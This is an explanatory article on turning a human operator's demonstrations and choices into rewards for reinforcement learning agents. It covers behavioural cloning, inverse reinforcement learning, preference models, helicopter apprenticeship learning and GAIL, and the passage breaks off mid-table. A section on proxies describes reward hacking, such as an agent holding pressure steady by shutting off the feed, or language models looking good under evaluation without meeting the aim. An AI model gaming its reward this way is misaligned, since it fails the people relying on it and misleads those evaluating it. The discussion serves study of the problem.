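# Rewarding an autonomous agent for acting as its human operator would

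## How an operator's choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward in future. In chess, the reward is easy to define as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For most of the work people do, nobody can write down a suitable reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and warned that a simple formula based on a robot's sensors will often reward something other than what its designers intended. But the choices of an *operator*, a person who can do the job or at least recognise when it is done well, carry information about the missing reward.

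### A plant and its log

Suppose one operator has run a small chemical plant for years. Every minute, the control system logs the temperature, the pressure, the tank level and the operator's setting for the cooling valve. The readings at one moment are the *state*, and the valve setting is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The operator has a policy, though they probably couldn't write it out, and training is supposed to give the agent its own. The log is a *demonstration*, a record of the states the operator encountered and the actions they took in them.

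An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not maximise the reward of the present minute alone. Opening the valve now may cost some output and prevent a shutdown an hour later. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise, the return, as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

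Here π is the policy, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at minute t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 in three successive minutes add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The plant determines which states and actions are possible and how actions change the state, but someone has to supply R.

### Paying for a match

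The literal way to reward an agent for acting as the operator would is to give it a reward of 1 when its action matches the operator's and 0 otherwise. On the logged states this needs no trial and error, because the best policy is the one that predicts the operator's action most often. Training a policy to make that prediction with supervised learning is called *behavioural cloning*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes its most basic form, which minimises the share of logged steps on which the policy and the operator differ. This is the same as maximising the average match reward over those steps.

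The scheme has nothing to compare an action with when the log has no entry for the current state. If the log covers temperatures from 70 to 85 degrees and the tank reaches 92, every valve setting earns 0, whether sensible or disastrous. Asking the operator each time would fix this, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than any operator will sit through. Training therefore uses a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour in any state, in place of the operator's judgement.

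This argument leaves out future rewards, though. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) kept the constant reward, 1 for the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else, but trained the agent by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. Because the return counts future rewards, an action that was never demonstrated gains value if it leads back to demonstrated states. They tested this in a car-racing game by starting the car turned 90 degrees, a position absent from the demonstrations. The cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. The SQIL agent turned back onto the track and scored 375, against 480 for the expert. From the ordinary start the two methods did about equally well (698 and 704).

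Practice was essential to this. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, the SQIL agent succeeded 89% of the time, while a version that learned from the demonstrations alone succeeded 12% of the time. So a fixed reward can be enough when the agent can practise and can get back to a state recorded in the log. A tank at 92 degrees can probably be brought back to one, but a plant with a failed pump may not be. If it can't, every action from then on scores 0, and only a reward that depends on temperature and pressure can rank the options.

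### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy trains on states the operator's actions produced, but when it runs, its own actions affect which states it encounters. If it leaves the valve slightly too far closed, the tank gets slightly warmer than the operator ever allowed. The policy has no training data at that temperature, so its next error is likely to be larger.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step on the operator's states, over a run of T steps. An error at any step can lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes for up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the expected number would be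 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, but it can reach 10 if they do.

More of the same data does not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a person's driving, and it kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed a recovery. They fixed this with DAgger, a method in which the learned policy drives, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. The method requires an operator to stay available to label the agent's mistakes.

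Later theoretical results have both raised and lowered the bound. Foster and colleagues showed that the shortfall need not grow quadratically with T. Their result assumes that cloning minimises the logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability the policy gives to the operator's action), that one policy serves all time steps, and that the candidate policies include the operator's own. Under these conditions, the shortfall for a deterministic operator grows only in proportion to T, and if the total reward per run has a fixed ceiling, it does not grow with T.

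The error can be worse when actions are continuous, as with a cooling valve that can take any setting between open and shut. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it can grow exponentially with T, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two plants whose logs the learner cannot tell apart. A controller that copies the operator closely enough to suit one plant destabilises the other. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not apply here because it requires a closeness to the operator's policy that no learner can attain when the operator is deterministic and actions are continuous.

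The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. This includes methods that infer a reward but never let the agent practise, so learning a reward does not solve the problem by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues identify remedies including policies that commit to several actions at a time and logs that cover a wide enough range of possible states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still lists drift as a limitation of all variants of cloning, and adds that demonstrations contain errors and a mixture of operators' styles. For example, two shifts may well run the same plant differently.

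### Three routes to a learned reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which the operator's logged behaviour would be good, then trains an agent on that function. If the operator always opens the valve at 80 degrees, a heavy penalty on temperatures above 85 would explain the habit, and the penalty applies at 92 degrees too. Early versions matched the operator's averages on a chosen list of properties of behaviour, called the *feature map*. The method now works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It is still hard to identify the operator's reward function, because many reward functions explain the same log.

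The reward can also measure how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the operator's, without reference to the goal. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the two apart, and the agent receives more reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the operator's. This reward can be hard to learn. In the car-racing test with the turned start, an agent trained this way scored −97, below random driving at −21. Reddy and colleagues attributed the low score to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

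*Comparisons* require less of the operator, who only has to say which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and let them choose one, call the two equal, or decline to compare. They typically answered in three to five seconds. The method suits tasks that a person can judge but not perform, such as moving a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Even if the plant's operator has never run it at double output, they could still pick the better of two simulated runs.

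### The noisy-choice model

Operators are not perfectly reliable, so a method that learns from their choices needs a model of how reward and choice connect. The usual one is the Boltzmann model. An operator facing a set of options picks option c with probability

$$P(c)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where r(c) is the option's reward and β measures reliability. At β = 0 the operator picks at random; as β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, pointed out that demonstrations and comparisons both fit this formula and differ only in the set of options. In a comparison the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration they are all the things the operator could have done instead, a list the designer has to guess.

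With two options and β = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

For behaviour that unfolds over time, r_A is the sum of the rewards along clip A. If the sum is 3 for clip A and 1 for the other clip, the model predicts that the operator picks A with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8, or 88%. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the sums.

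The same calculation can also infer rewards from choices. If an operator picks A over B 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, which implies a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, assuming β = 1. The choices depend only on β times the gap, so an analyst who assumes β = 2 would infer a gap of 0.55 from the same choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

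To fit a reward model, the training procedure adjusts its parameters to minimise

$$L=-\sum \ln P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

over all the operator's comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. When the model predicts A at 88% and the operator picks A, the loss is 0.13. When the operator picks B it is 2.13, and the parameters move much further.

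### What a consistent operator supplies

If the operator picks A every time, the data set no upper limit on the estimated reward gap. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of five wins in five games. The probability that best fits this record is exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap under Bradley–Terry. A gap of 5 already gives A a 99.3% chance of being picked, but a gap of 10 fits slightly better, and a gap of 20 better still.

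When the data can't determine the size of the gap, a penalty on large gaps does. One of Glickman's versions of this penalty adds δ imaginary wins to each side, so the fitted gap after five straight wins is ln((5 + δ)/δ). An analyst who thinks a single win should imply a 75% chance of winning again sets δ = 1/2 and gets a gap of 2.4. An analyst who thinks it should imply a 99% chance sets δ = 1/98 and gets 6.2. The five answers are the same in both cases, so the gaps differ only because the analysts chose different values of δ.

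Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in their reward model. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so one mistaken answer on an easy pair could add at most about 3 units of loss. The problem persists in newer models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 in Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a term to limit the gap between rewards.

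Perfectly consistent choices fix the order of the options but not how far apart their rewards are. Those distances can be estimated from how often the operator picks one option over another, such as 75% of the time for one pair and 60% for another, provided the inconsistency follows the model. An agent needs the distances as soon as it faces risk. Suppose the operator always prefers high output to normal output, and normal output to a shutdown. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit those choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If the agent must choose between normal output for certain and an even chance of high output or a shutdown (worth 5 on average), it will choose normal output under the first set of rewards and the gamble under the second.

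Nor does consistency make the operator right. Someone who always runs the tank too hot gives beautifully consistent answers.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the two can differ. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second. A proxy that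 rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

By that standard, practically every learned reward is hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to which rewards will cause trouble. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hacking relative to a starting point, the *base policy*. A function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Optimising that proxy counts as hacking if it results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove roughly as people do,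 but the correlation broke down once an agent optimised speed. With language models, the failure is usually less obvious. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the model learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying aim.

For the plant, the operator's policy is the natural base policy. A reward model fitted to the log might score steady pressure highly, because pressure is steady when the operator runs the plant well. But an agent can also hold the pressure steady by shutting off the feed. This counts as reward hacking if the plant then does worse than it did under the operator, but not if it does a little better and still falls short of what was possible. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the agent for straying from the base policy's states and actions sets a lower bound on the true reward, and that a weaker penalty is enough when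 the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward.

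## Apprenticeship learning: simulated driving and helicopter flight

A driver on a busy highway weighs several things at once, including speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic is different every time, so they proposed inferring a reward from the recording. They proved that the resulting agent performs about as well as the operator, judged by the operator's own standard, even if the inferred reward is wrong.

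### Features and feature expectations

The proof assumes that the operator's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, the entries of the feature map, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. Another might be 1 when the car is touching another car. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, the reward is

$$R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w^*_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

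Here k is the number of features. The operator's weights w\* are unknown, and the method assumes only that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return of a policy is w\*·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the operator's feature expectations, written μ_E, does as well as the operator without knowing w\*. The demonstrations give an estimate of μ_E.

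### The algorithm

The algorithm looks for a policy with feature expectations close to μ_E.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations, for instance by running it in a simulator.
2. Find the weights under which the operator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin t:

$$t=\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_j)$$

3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
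4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 produces a guess at the operator's reward, using the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Later methods replace this calculation with a neural discriminator. When the loop stops, the designer has a list of policies and can inspect them and pick one. Alternatively, the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E.

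Suppose there are two features, time in the right lane and time in collision. Multiplying feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into averages between 0 and 1, which are easier to read. The operator spends 80% of the time in the right lane, leaves it only to pass slower cars, and never collides, so μ_E = (0.8, 0). The starting policy also never collides but spends only 60% of the time in the right lane, so its feature expectations are (0.6, 0).

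These two differ only in how much time they spend in the right lane, so step 2 returns the weights (1, 0), with a margin of 0.2. An agent trained on that reward always stays in the right lane and hits any car in its way. Suppose it spends 30% of the time in collision, giving (1, 0.3). The weights that best separate the operator from both policies are now (0.6, −0.8). They give the operator 0.48 and each policy 0.36, a margin of 0.12. Under these weights, leaving the lane to avoid a car earns more reward than staying and hitting it. If avoiding every car requires at least 20% of the time outside the lane, the next policy reaches (0.8, 0), the margin is zero and the loop ends.

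The operator's real weights might be (0.1, −0.9). The agent drives the same way under either set, and under any other set in which the collision penalty is more than two-thirds of the lane reward, so the ambiguity does no harm as long as the traffic stays the same.

### The guarantee

If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the operator's, its return is too:

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;1\cdot\varepsilon$$

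The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1. In the example, an agent that ended at (0.78, 0.01) would be 0.022 away from the operator, so it could lose at most 0.022 under any permitted weights. With weights of (0.1, −0.9), it would lose 0.011.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

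$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. This is a cautious figure. With 15 features, an average loss of at most 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, and the driving experiment used one.

The feature map is a bigger worry because the operator may care about something that no weighted sum of the features captures. The agent can then match the operator on every feature and still neglect it. The extra loss is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward the features miss in any state. That amount could be large if, for example, a driver hates tailgating and the feature map omits following distance.

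In return, the designer needs fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. A policy that copied the demonstrated action in familiar cells and acted at random elsewhere had to learn what to do in each of the 16,384 cells separately. The apprenticeship algorithm had to find only 64 weights, and it approached the operator's performance with far fewer demonstrations.

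### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The agent could steer into any of three lanes or onto the ground on either side. The feature map had 15 entries, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 recorded states per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

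| Style demonstrated | Collision, operator | Collision, agent | Right lane, operator | Right lane, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Right lane nasty: drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
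| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In four of the driving styles, the share of time the agent spent in each lane and in collisions was within five percentage points of the operator's. The nasty agent used the right lane more and the middle lane less than its operator, and hit slightly more cars. The researchers never specified a true reward against which they could score the agents, so they judged only qualitatively that the agents had reproduced every style.

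The theory guarantees nothing about the inferred weights, but here the demonstrations were enough to distinguish an aim from a side effect, at least when the features included both. The "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" operators each spent 6% of the time in collision, the first deliberately and the second through indifference. For the "right lane nasty" operator, the algorithm gave collisions the largest weight among the main features (+0.108). For the "middle lane" operator, it gave collisions almost no weight (+0.009), compared with +0.813 for being in the middle lane.

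The method does not favour good driving. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the agent will reproduce every quirk of the operator that a linear function of the features can measure.

### A helicopter that could not afford bad guesses

An intermediate policy that drives into other cars does no damage in a simulator, but a bad policy can wreck a real aircraft. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, worked with a competition-class model helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They needed a pilot's flights even to build their simulator, because standard exploration methods deliberately visit unfamiliar states and would have crashed the helicopter. The team recorded the pilot, fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recording and refined the model after test flights.

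The helicopter reward had 24 features, made up of squared errors relative to a target path, running totals of those errors, squared control inputs and squared changes in the inputs. The team ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but the intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. They then set the weights by hand using the same logic, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, the helicopter oscillated under the first controller for a forward flip but not when the pilot flew the flip, so the team increased the penalty on rapid changes in the controls.

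The helicopter could then repeat flips and rolls without pausing. It also flew "funnels", fast circles flown sideways with the tail or nose pointing at the centre. Over twelve tail-in circuits its root-mean-square position error was 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can match that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

The engineers had also specified the target paths by hand. This worked for flips and rolls but failed repeatedly for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. A person can easily draw a path that the helicopter physically cannot follow.

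### Several flawed flights, one intended path

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) inferred the target path from demonstrations by the pilot, Garett Oku. According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, Oku could fly aerobatics with helicopters he had never seen before. Even he could not fly these manoeuvres perfectly, but his attempts went wrong in different ways, so combining them gave information about the path he intended.

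Averaging the attempts moment by moment does not recover it. One flight may be half a second ahead of another, so the average combines different parts of the manoeuvre, and the resulting path may violate the helicopter's dynamics. Coates and colleagues instead treated each recording as a distorted view of one hidden path:

$$y_j=z_{\tau_j}+\delta_j+\text{noise}$$

Here y_j is the j-th recorded moment of a flight, z is the intended path, τ_j is the point on that path the pilot had reached, and δ_j is a slow drift in position. The intended path must also obey the model of the helicopter's dynamics.

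The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, to stretch and compress each recording in time to match the current estimate of the path. It then holds the timing fixed and re-estimates the path and the sizes of the errors. The team could also add the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as that a good flip stays in one place or that a loop lies in a vertical plane.

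*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the complete system. The pilot flew each manoeuvre or airshow about ten times, and the team used the best five or so. The reward penalised deviation from the inferred path and abrupt changes in the controls. A fairly wide range of such rewards worked, probably because the path was very close to one the helicopter could fly.

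The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. In an airshow of eleven manoeuvres flown in rapid sequence, its root-mean-square position error fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75 metres after the team added the new flight data to the dynamics model. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. His opinion matters because the error figures measure distance from a path that the researchers' method inferred, and only he could say whether it was the path he meant to fly.

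Some flights departed further from the recordings. For landings with the engine off, the team slowed down the pilot's best recording of the final flare so that the helicopter would end with no horizontal speed. All 25 landings were gentle and caused no damage. "Chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, combines continuous flipping with a fast spin. The pilot demonstrated only flips in place, and the controller added a spin of 320 degrees per second.

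An agent that matched the pilot's averages would have matched his errors too. The helicopter could surpass him because its reward was based on the path he was trying to fly. But this kind of reward suits only tasks where success means following one path. It would not work for highway driving, where the right path depends on the other cars.

### When operators choose differently

The helicopter method treats every difference between demonstrations as error, but taxi drivers who take different routes between the same two places may not be making mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that matching feature expectations does not determine which policy to learn in such cases. No single optimal policy reproduces a mixture of choices, and many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations.

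Their solution was to choose, among all the probability distributions over paths that match the operators' average feature counts, the one with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the features imply. For a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ, the result is

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})}$$

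where θ holds the reward weights. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and whole paths as the options. The formula is exact when each action has a certain outcome, as on a road map. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.

Suppose two routes differ only in that the first has no hard left turns and the second has two, and drivers take the first 70% of the time. Any negative weight on left turns makes the first route optimal every time. Abbeel and Ng's method would reproduce the split by following the first route on 70% of runs and the second on 30%, without measuring how much drivers dislike the turns. Under the maximum-entropy model, the odds of 7 to 3 imply a weight of −0.42 per turn. If a third route with one hard left turn becomes available, the model predicts shares of 48%, 31% and 21% for the routes with zero, one and two turns.

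To fit θ, the procedure raises the probability of the demonstrated paths. The slope it follows is the difference between the operators' feature counts and the model's:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

At the best fit this difference is zero. The model's expected feature counts then equal the operators', so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

Assigning probabilities to whole paths also keeps the placement of junctions from distorting those probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two share their first road, a model that treats each junction as a separate noisy choice gives the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, and these figures change for the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

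Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each path with 22 features, which gave its mileage on each type of road and the number of each kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

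Given the start and end of a trip, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best version of the junction-by-junction model. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips for the maximum-entropy model, 43.1% for the fastest route and 50.8% for the junction model. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning preferences at all, which both models did. The advantage of assigning probabilities to whole paths was clearer in the likelihoods. On a typical trip, the maximum-entropy model gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the junction model did. Both results use one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so they describe collective preferences that may not match those of any individual driver.

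The idea spread beyond route prediction. Rawat and Rust trace soft Q-learning to it. This reinforcement learning method adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the agent keeps trying every action. They also show that the resulting choice probabilities have the same form as those economists use to infer preferences from people's decisions over time. The Google Maps route model, which they call the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, has 360 million parameters, compared with the Pittsburgh model's 22 features.

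### Rewards from five robot demonstrations

Current work on robot arms shares Abbeel and Ng's aim of turning a few demonstrations into a reward that still applies when the situation changes. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) list the 2004 and 2008 algorithms among the classical approaches, and object that such methods often need features chosen in advance, strong assumptions or many demonstrations. Their system, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations and uses a language model to write the reward formula.

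FLORA first tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and discards the rest of the camera image. The language model then writes a short program that converts these points' positions into a progress score Φ. A numerical search tunes the program's constants, chiefly so that the score rises steadily through the demonstrations and identifies the right stage of the task. The language model then uses the results, including those on two demonstrations held back from the tuning, to revise the program.

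The agent does not receive the progress score itself, because then it could earn reward indefinitely by hovering near the goal. It receives

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where R is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, moving from a progress of 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2 and slipping back costs 0.2, so going round in circles earns nothing. A reward of this form leaves the best policies for R unchanged. FLORA adds bonuses for progress milestones that a later slip does not cancel, and Xu and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives. They describe this as eliminating reward hacking by construction, but the guarantee is only as good as R. If the success detector can mistake a failure for a success, the agent can still exploit it.

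On a real Franka robot arm, agents trained with FLORA's reward for 20 minutes succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials at both inserting a peg and opening a box. Agents trained with ReWiND, a reward model pretrained on large robot datasets, succeeded in 5 and 8 out of 20, although they caught up by 40 minutes. On the harder task of unscrewing a light bulb, FLORA's agents succeeded in 9 out of 20 trials after an hour, and agents trained with the alternatives never succeeded. The researchers then reused the box-opening reward, without retraining it, to train agents after moving the box, turning the camera by nearly 45 degrees or switching to a different box. After 30 minutes, these agents succeeded in 15 to 20 out of 20 trials, compared with 0 to 10 with ReWiND.

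What the reward model could express mattered as much as it had in 2004. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that took the same tracked points as input, the network followed progress through successful runs slightly better (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97). But it was worse at ranking successes, partial successes and random behaviour, where the correlation with the simulator's own ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The network learned from five successful demonstrations, which contained no examples of failure, and it had no other information about what failure looks like.

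The demonstrations still had to be varied and reasonably good. In a simulated lever-pulling task, a scripted controller supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers measured how well the reward ranked behaviour from new starting positions. Demonstrations covering the full range of positions gave a correlation of 0.92, and those covering an eighth of it gave 0.17. The correlation was 0.93 when three of the five demonstrations were noisy, but 0.13 when all five were.

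FLORA also assumes that the robot never needs to undo progress. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partly out and try again at a different angle, but the reward penalises the withdrawal.

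## Generative adversarial imitation: a reward for being indistinguishable from the operator

Abbeel and Ng's agent could copy only what the feature map listed, and it had to relearn how to drive for every new guess at the weights. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed both restrictions with a method called GAIL, which replaces the weighted features with a neural discriminator and alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the agent. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

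### The training loop

GAIL starts from a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator D on pairs of a state and an action, with a target of 1 for the operator's pairs and 0 for the agent's.
3. Give each of the agent's actions a reward of −log(1 − D), which is large when the discriminator mistakes the action for the operator's.
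4. Change the policy slightly towards higher total reward, using reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1.

The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{operator}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ is the weight on it. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. (They label the agent's behaviour 1 and the operator's 0. The formula above follows the more common later convention.)

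Write p_operator for how often the operator is in state s and takes action a, and p_agent for the same frequency in the agent's behaviour. For that one pair, the discriminator's objective is p_operator log D + p_agent log(1 − D). It peaks where p_operator/D = p_agent/(1 − D), so the optimal discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_{\text{operator}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{operator}}(s,a)+p_{\text{agent}}(s,a)}$$

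With this discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. The divergence is zero only when the frequencies are identical, and each set of frequencies comes from only one policy. Bringing the divergence to zero therefore guarantees that the agent has copied the operator exactly, while matching a few feature averages does not.

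### One braking decision

Suppose the car in front slows down. The operator brakes 80% of the time and the agent 20%, and both meet this situation equally often. Braking then scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and not braking scores 0.2. The table shows how the scores and rewards change as the agent brakes more or less often.

| Agent brakes | D for braking | D for not braking | Reward for braking | Reward for not braking |
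|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.61 |

An agent paid 1 for every match with the operator would brake every time, because that matches most often. GAIL pushes the agent towards 80% from either side. At 80%, every action scores 0.5 and the signal vanishes. (If the agent is physically unable to drive as the operator does, the scores never even out, a problem that the block-stacking example takes up.)

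The frequencies cover states as well as actions. Suppose the agent, still braking 20% of the time, follows so closely that it meets this situation four times as often as the operator. The score for braking falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the score for not braking falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Because both actions now earn less and the return includes future rewards, the agent gains by keeping its distance. Behavioral cloning doesn't reward the agent for staying where the operator would be.

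### The original control experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 17 controls run. The "operator" in each task was a policy they had already trained on the true reward, so the demonstrations were probably more consistent than a person's would be. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores on the six harder tasks with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations.

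| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
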